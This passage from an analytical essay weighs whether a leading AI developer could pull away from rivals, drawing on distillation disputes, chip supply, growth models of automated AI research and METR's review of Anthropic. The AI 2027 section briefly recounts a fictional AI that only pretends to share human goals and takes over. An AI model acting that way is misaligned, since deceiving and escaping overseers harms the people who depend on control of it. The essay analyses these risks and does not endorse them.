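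Readers also had to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The gap between companies' internal models might be easier to publish than the evidence METR had to leave out. An evaluator with access to several companies could run the same private tests on each one's best unreleased model, with equal computing budgets, and report only the lag in months. Competitors would learn where they stood, a drawback Pachocki accepted in publishing OpenAI's losses, but not how the leader got ahead.

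## How followers catch up and what holds them back

A follower has six main ways to catch up. It can read published research, download a model, train on the answers of a rival's model, hire a rival's staff, steal a rival's secrets, or work out the same ideas for itself. Secrecy blocks some of these routes and barely affects others. A follower's supply of chips and money also limits how much it can do with what it learns.

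### How DeepSeek reproduced o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning but withheld the details and the model's full reasoning. In January 2025, 4.3 months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1-preview on several benchmarks.

Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, so they could pursue it without worrying that it was a dead end. DeepSeek still had to find a method. It started with V3, a model it had already pretrained, and rewarded the model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek then published R1's weights and a paper describing the training, which made it much easier for the next developer to follow.

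R1 narrowed China's gap with the frontier, but the gap has since widened. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), compares the best American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its figures, which are approximate readings from a chart, show the gap falling from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, 3 points is about two and a half months of progress and 9 points is nearly eight months.

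American security agencies dispute how much of R1 was DeepSeek's own work. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in a joint advisory from September 2026 that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 partly on answers it had extracted from American models. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of that data.

The agencies' list of source models fits R1 poorly. It includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released seven months after R1, so copying from GPT-5 can only have helped later versions. It omits o1, which reasons at length. GPT-4o is on the list and is old enough to have contributed to R1, but it doesn't reason that way. Unless the list is incomplete, DeepSeek probably got R1's reasoning ability mostly from its own reinforcement learning, even if American models supplied other training data.

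### Papers, downloads, people and secrets

Google lost a large advantage by publishing its research. In 2017, its researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI used it in its first GPT model a year later and released a popular chatbot in 2022, before Google did. Leading companies are now more careful about what they publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's report.

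A follower can download a finished model instead of paying to pretrain its own. Kimi K3 was about three months behind the best closed model on Raschka's measure when Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, so any company with enough chips could start from there. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models. A download alone can't take a company past the best open model, but it frees money for improvements.

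Meta's recovery from far behind the frontier suggests that hiring may help a developer catch up. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals for a new laboratory, and by April 2026 it was near the frontier again. Meta also had many chips, so hiring alone doesn't explain its recovery.

Theft is harder to measure because successful thieves rarely disclose it. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Nobody has shown publicly that those files improved a Chinese model. Stolen weights would help a follower faster than stolen documents, since the thief would already have a finished model. But the thief would still need chips to run it and might not know how to build its successor.

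Followers can be slow to rediscover a method even when they know roughly what to look for. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, compares each company's progress on Epoch's index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart.

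If so, the leader's advantage spread to its closest rival, but much more slowly than R1's benchmark scores suggest. Matching the first reasoning model was easier than getting the full benefit of the method. The more common explanation of Anthropic's acceleration is that coding agents sped up its research. That would instead support a lasting lead, since Anthropic would have been using its own models to move faster.

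### The dispute over distillation

To distil a rival's model, a follower collects that model's answers to many questions or tasks and trains its own model on them. This can teach the follower's model things it might otherwise learn only through long and expensive trial and error. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

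In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) put a single Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges. On 30 September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

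These counts come from the companies that say they were the victims. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. This is a fair defence of the technique, but it doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts.

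Nobody has produced a good estimate of how much of China's catch-up is due to distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development, but they don't say by how much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. SCSP, which wants stronger protection against distillation, concedes that benchmark scores can't separate its effect from Chinese engineers' own progress.

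The number of exchanges with Claude is a poor guide to how good a developer's model is. In SCSP's breakdown of Anthropic's earlier reports, DeepSeek accounts for about 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million, MiniMax for 13 million and Alibaba for 28.8 million, yet Moonshot had the best open-weight model in November 2026. The figures cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic detected, so Moonshot may have relied more heavily on other models.

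Kimi K3 is a more informative case. The agencies allege that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had a few weeks at most to use the data. The data could have influenced the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the pretraining before then. K3 still scored lower than Fable 5 on Epoch's index, 158 to 163.

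The agencies describe billions of extracted tokens, whereas developers pretrain large models on trillions. This is further evidence that distillation probably explains much more of how followers pick up a leader's newest skills than of how they build a capable model in the first place. Distillation might also help explain why Chinese models do better on public tests than on private ones, though test questions leaking into the training data would have the same effect.

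### Which routes a secretive leader can close

A leader can keep its methods private while still selling access to its models, or it can also keep its best models for internal use. The second option costs it revenue but leaves followers fewer ways to catch up.

| Route | The leader stops publishing its methods | The leader also stops releasing its models |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Closed for the leader's own work | Closed for the leader's own work |
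| Downloadable models | Open if other developers publish weights | Open if other developers publish weights |
| Distillation | Open | Closed for new models |
| Hiring | Open | Open |
| Theft | Open | Open |
| Rediscovery | Open, but with fewer clues | Open, with still fewer clues |

Restrictions on how models are used can also make it harder for followers to catch up. Anthropic has made Fable less useful for AI research, and companies can block suspicious accounts or alter the answers they receive. But SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so a company needs to detect copying quickly. The Chinese companies also used resellers to hide where requests came from.

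A follower's dependence on the leader matters most if the leader slows down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States through channels such as distillation, espionage, returning staff and smuggled chips. They argue that the current lag is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies chose to slow down, because the derived part would slow down too.

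When a leader slows down, how long a follower takes to catch up depends on how much of its progress relies on the leader, as well as on how far behind it is. Suppose the follower is six months of progress behind, both are moving at the same speed, and the leader then halves its pace. If none of the follower's progress depends on the leader, it catches up in 12 months. If half does, the follower slows to three quarters of its old speed and needs 24 months. If all of it does, the follower never catches up.

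### Chips and data centres

Followers need hardware as well as the knowledge of how to build a model. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how far behind these restrictions have left one of China's largest AI data centres.

Researchers used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment on the roofs, and calculated that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing hardware. Three of the buildings appeared to be running. The researchers used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that these three held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about three quarters of the work of Nvidia's H100, so the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

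The Chinese data centre Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The 90 per cent range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028, and they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

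China has a much greater shortage of chips than of data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put its data-centre capacity of all kinds at over 24 gigawatts, more than 40 per cent of the United States' 56 gigawatts. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

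Huawei also lacks the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects China to make more of this memory, but expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. According to an earlier Epoch AI analysis, Chinese developers also prefer Western chips because the software for domestic ones is unstable and poorly documented.

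US export policy could change how much computing power China has faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. Chinese companies can also rent American chips through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that the rules don't cap these rentals and that nobody outside the cloud companies knows the total. Estimates based on chips in China therefore understate the computing power Chinese developers can use.

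Chips don't guarantee a lead either. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, but its AI developer, xAI, has trailed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for much of the past two years.

### What it takes to train one model

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and worried that needing so little compute would make secret AI projects much harder to detect.

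China could carry out a training run of this size. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that, the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. If Horinger has the lowest plausible number of chips, the run would take 80 days. Colossus 2 could complete it in less than three days.

So the chip shortage does not prevent a Chinese company from training a model on the scale of most 2026 Claude models. But the company might not get an equally good model from the same number of operations. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, IT之家 reported. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. A follower that lacks those algorithms would need more chips to get the same result.

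Some algorithms also help less at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A company with few chips might test such a technique and wrongly conclude it was hardly worth using.

Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that McCandlish's statement covers only "most" Claude models, which need not include the largest. Nesov considered the possibility that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and guessed that methods discovered since then might cut that to a third. If so, a follower with those methods could soon train an equally good model with 10²⁶ operations, while one without them would still need three times as many.

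The final training run is only part of the cost. Researchers need chips to test ideas, most of which fail, and companies need more to serve customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

By this formula, a developer with equally good researchers but one fourteenth of the computing power would make original progress about 30 per cent as fast. The exponents are estimates, but the formula helps explain how China can stay within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. A follower doesn't have to repeat all the leader's failed experiments. It needs many more chips to take the lead, or to keep up if the leader stops revealing which ideas work.

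RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing power. China didn't quite match them, but the distinction between model quality and total computing power still holds. A country with more chips can run more copies of an equally good model and use them in more of its economy.

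### Whether costs leave room for many developers

Training and research cost the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a billion, which favours companies with many customers. Suppose each developer spends $10 billion a year on research and training and keeps half its revenue after paying to run its models. Each needs $20 billion in annual revenue to break even, so a market worth $100 billion a year can support five developers of equal size. If research and training costs quadruple while the market only doubles, the market can support only two.

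Costs are rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, though some of that spending goes to serving customers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* compares the roughly 25,000 chips used to train GPT-4 with the millions that experts forecast for training runs in 2030. Hundreds of AI startups have raised $100 million or more, but Second Thoughts found that OpenAI and Anthropic were leading.

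McCandlish's figure suggests that the price of a single frontier model may not have risen as fast as those forecasts imply. That leaves more room for followers if they can learn the methods. The cost of running models also works against concentration. A film company can stream the same film to another customer for almost nothing, but an AI company needs more computing power for every extra customer, so it saves less by being large.

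Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced AI developers together had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest belongs to cloud companies, which could rent it to a challenger with enough money. On this evidence, a market with a handful of leading developers seems more likely than one with a single supplier, but it could easily shrink to two or three.

### Whether a leader can do without its partners

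Even a company well ahead of its rivals depends on others for money, chips and sales. If the company can't escape this dependence, AGI will come from an ecosystem of businesses, and its executives won't be able to do whatever they like with AGI. The scenario *AI 2027* gives its leading company almost unlimited capital and rapidly growing revenue, so these constraints hardly affect it.

A company that spends more than it earns has to keep raising money, and each new investor gains some knowledge of what the company is doing and some influence over it. Suppliers pose the same problem, and changing them doesn't remove it. OpenAI reduced its reliance on Microsoft by planning its own data centres, but then needed capital from SoftBank and servers from Oracle. A company that designs its own chips still needs the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them.

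The need to earn money from customers also limits the leader. *AI 2027* drew on a forecast that OpenAI could earn $100 billion a year by mid-2027, largely by renting out AI workers for $2,000 to $20,000 a month. Rivals less than a year behind would push those prices down. In AISI's tests, a Chinese model has already done some cyber tasks for less than half the price of an American one. To earn enough, the leader would have to move chips from research to serving customers and rely on other firms to adapt its AI to particular workplaces, which would slow its progress.

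AI developers depend on investors and suppliers, but this may not produce several winners. Investors in the leading company usually make more money if it gets further ahead. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, support from Microsoft, a powerful partner, helped him return within days and weakened the board's control over the chief executive. Suppliers have a stronger reason to preserve competition, because a chip manufacturer with only one large customer would have little bargaining power.

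The constraints also vary by company. Google designs its own AI chips, runs its own cloud and earns large profits from advertising. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI computing power. Either could fund research for years without raising money from AI investors, although its shareholders could object. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their strongest models from customers for months, so the need for revenue does not force a company to sell every model it has.

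The argument also becomes much weaker once a company has superintelligence. The company might then earn money without other firms' help, use its existing chips more efficiently, or persuade its partners to accept almost anything. It would still need factories to make more chips, so manufacturers would keep some influence for a while. Investors, suppliers and customers would therefore have to use most of their power before that point, which they can do only if they know how capable the company's internal models are.

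## Whether AI that automates AI research would widen a lead

Investors, suppliers and customers can restrain a leading developer only if they have time to react. If AI takes over the research that produces better AI, progress might become much faster and turn a lead of a few months into an enormous gap in capability. Economists study this possibility with a small growth model, in which the outcome depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the research gets harder.

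### The growth model

A software intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-driven improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms, without extra chips. In the model, A is the level of a developer's software. When A doubles, the developer can train an equally good AI with half the computing power.

Software improves as research accumulates. If I is all the research effort the developer has put in so far, then, in suitable units,

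A = I^r.

The returns parameter r is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times better. If r is 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple to make the software twice as good.

Once AI does all the research, better software also produces more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. The research effort added each month is therefore proportional to A.

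Each doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the developer now works twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and progress is steady. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. At r = 0.7 each takes 35 per cent longer, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

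### Two developers three months apart

Suppose two developers follow this curve three months apart, and each one's software is improving at a rate of one doubling every three months when AI takes over its research. The table shows the leader's software as a multiple of the follower's. In the last column, software can never become more than 1,000 times better than it was at the start.

| Months since the leader automated | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.2 with a ceiling |
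|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 18 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| 21 | 1.3 | 17 | 1 |
| 24 | 1.2 | about 260 | 1 |

The follower is always three months behind until it reaches the ceiling. Only the value of those three months changes.

Capability rises much more slowly than A, so a 260-fold lead in A gives a much smaller lead in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope from Epoch AI's data that works out to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling of software. With that slope, the leader at r = 1.2 is about 5 points ahead in month 3 and 36 points ahead in month 24. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, those gaps equal about four months and two and a half years of progress. At r = 0.7, the gap in month 24 equals about five weeks.

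At r = 1.2 without a ceiling, the leader's software becomes infinitely good in month 26. This is impossible, so something must eventually slow progress. With the ceiling, the leader's advantage is greatest shortly before it disappears. The leader runs out of improvements just before month 18, and the follower catches up three months later.

Real progress would probably slow gradually. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a limit that makes research harder as AI approaches it, so any self-amplifying growth eventually subsides. A new architecture or scientific insight could raise the limit and start another burst of growth. If the leader made that discovery and kept it secret, it could widen its lead again.

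### Estimates of r

When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of both chips and staff at roughly threefold a year. They use a 2024 estimate that algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, which makes r about 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5 times a year for small pretraining runs to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples each year, these imply values of r from 0.4 to 2.1. Research effort may have grown faster than that recently, which would mean a lower r for the same progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in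 six months.

The simple model also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to A, which it may not. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how much one extra point on the Epoch index must add to research productivity for acceleration to sustain itself. The threshold is 15 per cent if r is 1, about 13 per cent if r is 1.2 and 22 per cent if r is 0.7. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so with r at 1, the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

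Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent a point, so the feedback was a little over half as strong as it would need to be. They spread the roughly fourfold productivity gain that engineers at Anthropic attributed to Claude over the 16 points that Claude models gained between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8.

Even that may be too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Redwood Research's post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the claim as meaning that AI helps as much as if staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and calls this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had cited in a risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size and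 how Anthropic had framed the questions.

The figure is also an average over a period in which coding agents improved greatly. Better models probably add more per point than weaker ones did, so the current figure could be well above 9 per cent. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine economists, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

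### Computing power and slow experiments

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training. If AI could produce ideas ten times as fast but the company had no additional chips for experiments, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

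How much this would slow research depends on whether more thought can replace some of the experiments. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far it can from changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. Eth and Davidson, who think an explosion is plausible, reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a developer can run more of them on the same chips.

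Algorithms that help mainly in large training runs could also hold back a self-improving developer. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 until the developer gets more chips. Researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind only because they expected to have more chips each year, and AI might find different ones if chips were scarce.

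A shortage of chips would slow an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't necessarily help followers. A leader with more chips than anyone else could still run more experiments, and its lead would depend on keeping that supply.

Research also takes time, because a developer must build and test a better AI before that AI can start improving the next one. Burtsev defines R as the ratio of how much an improvement raises later research productivity to how much harder further progress becomes. When R is above 1, small advantages grow, but by at most a factor of R per development cycle. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, an advantage takes almost two years to double. Hiring more people or buying more chips can't make an advantage grow faster than this limit unless it also shortens the cycle.

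### Whether followers could use the leader's AI

The discussion so far has assumed that the two developers learn nothing from each other. Burtsev also models several developers whose advances raise one another's productivity. For two similar developers, s is the effect of a developer's own advances on its later research, and p is the effect of its rival's advances on that research. Both are scaled so that a value of 1 offsets the growing difficulty of research. Burtsev's equations imply that overall progress accelerates if s + p is above 1, but a gap between the developers widens only if s − p is above 1.

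| Effect of own advances (s) | Effect of rival's advances (p) | Overall progress | Gap between the developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | Accelerates | Widens |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | Accelerates | Narrows |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Accelerates | Narrows |

In the second row, the leader's AI is good enough to drive an explosion by itself, but the lead still shrinks because the follower benefits from the leader's discoveries. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is therefore not enough to show that a leader will pull away.

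Burtsev simulated larger groups with invented parameters. When three laboratories kept most advances to themselves, their capabilities gradually diverged, and the first to build AGI needed another six years to reach superintelligence. When three laboratories shared advances freely, going from AGI to superintelligence took less than three years, even though they put in 20 per cent less effort. On these assumptions, sharing stops one laboratory from pulling far ahead but gives everyone less time to prepare.

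Whitfill doubts that recursive self-improvement would secure a lead, for a similar reason. Some people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have suggested that it could lock in America's lead over China. But if a company's AI builds a better one, which builds a third, a rival that can buy access to the third could use it to build a fourth and take the lead without paying for any of the earlier research.

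In the model's terms, Whitfill expects p to be large. The leader can reduce it by keeping its best AI for its own researchers and selling weaker or more specialised versions. It can also ration access, since a rival would need to run many copies to automate its own research. Anthropic's decision to make Fable less effective at frontier AI development is a mild restriction of this kind. But anyone who stole the AI's weights would get around all these restrictions.

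### The scenario AI 2027

The best-known story of a lead that widens in this way is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI to speed up its own research and keeps its best models in-house. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of one of these models and gives them to its leading developer, DeepCent. OpenBrain keeps building better AI researchers, and by autumn its algorithms are improving about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone.

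DeepCent is then only about two months behind, but at 50 times the old pace, that gap equals more than eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, and its AI, which has only pretended to share human goals, takes over. In the other, the American government gives OpenBrain its domestic rivals' computing power, which lets the company slow down and build a safer system without losing its lead.

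The scenario shows what would follow if returns to research were high and secrecy succeeded, but it is not evidence that either is true. In it, OpenBrain's American competitors never use its advances to overtake it, and no shortage of chips or ideas stops its progress before it builds superintelligence. If Whitfill is right about followers, the scenario becomes unrealistic once OpenBrain's best AI is useful to anyone else.

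### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed measurement so far of how fast AI research is accelerating. It estimates that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

The published evidence is mostly scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI,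 but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted the evaluators' reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. The redactions therefore conceal a judgement that people with full access might have disputed.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

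1. Overall progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so after several months of acceleration the required increase is perhaps tenfold.

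Anthropic staff say informally that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but a different assumption about experiments in the second step would change her estimate considerably.

A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1, because the model predicts a jump in speed when AI first takes over a lot of research, whatever r is. After that, the pace keeps rising if r is high enough and falls back if it isn't. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration continues to compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

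### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI publish many measurements of what their AI can do for researchers. The table gives some that have an earlier value for comparison.

| Company | Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Speed-up when a new model optimises training code | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
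| Anthropic | How often Claude's research decisions beat a human's | 50%, 2025 models | 64%, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Research tasks of two to four hours that agents complete unaided | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |

Tom's Hardware reported the first two rows, along with Anthropic's statement that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of that code. Progress may have increased less than the amount of code, since people may write longer programs, or more of them, when code is easier to produce.

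OpenAI's figure doubled in seven months, but it is an average, and results vary widely between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved complex code for running models. Such weaknesses can limit how much AI speeds up research as a whole. If people still have to do a quarter of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than four times as fast, however fast AI does the rest.

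OpenAI had reported in September that the agents had reached the level of a research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found from METR's independent evaluations of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

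### Whether it could happen in secret

A leader that wanted to stop rivals from learning its methods might also want to hide how fast it was progressing. Events in 2026 show that a company can hide its progress for a few months, even without trying very hard.

In August, Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but most readers would have inferred a smaller speed-up.

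The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly double the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August document, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it might "imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thought it had already met.

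Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Outsiders who saw only released models could easily have read them as showing one jump, at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying trend. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz puts the measured pace several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

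An explosion might also go unnoticed at first because, in Burtsev's model, growth changes very little when R rises just above 1. It looks like ordinary fast progress from more chips or staff, so a company might not know that its own research had become self-amplifying.

Hiding a long intelligence explosion from everyone would be much harder. Thousands of employees would have to stay quiet, and investors would want to know where their money was going. Anthropic invited METR in, and OpenAI publishes its own measurements. But neither was required to, and a delay of a few months leaves outsiders further behind as progress speeds up.

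### Whether the leader is pulling away

No published data yet show a leader's advantage growing because of automation. The most suggestive numbers come from METR, which found that scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.4 times for models across all developers. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Anthropic sped up more than the field as a whole.

Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR. Tests may have understated what Anthropic's earlier models could do, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so benchmark scores would be a poor way to compare them.

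Even if the difference is real, some of it came from a follower catching up. OpenAI ranked ahead of Anthropic at the top of Epoch's public rankings for most of the period before spring 2026. Automation may have helped Anthropic overtake the leader, which Whitfill's argument allows, rather than helping the leader extend its lead. OpenAI drew level again in September. By December its best released model was three points behind Anthropic's on Anthropic's index, which is less than a month of progress at the rate Anthropic's unreleased models had been improving.

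A widening gap would be more likely to appear between American and Chinese developers, because the Chinese have fewer chips with which to automate research. If the pace of American progress had doubled while the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, stayed the same number of months behind, the gap in index points should have doubled too. On Epoch AI's figures, it had barely grown by May 2026. But those figures leave out internal models and the months since May, when most of the strongest evidence of acceleration appeared.

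## Historical technological leads and wargames

Even if automated research gave one developer an enormous lead, it would still have to turn that lead into power over its rivals. Nobody has had the chance to do this with AGI, so the evidence comes from earlier technological leads and from wargames that simulate future ones. The closest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Nick Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* as a time when one country might have tried to create a singleton.

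### A monopoly with few bombs

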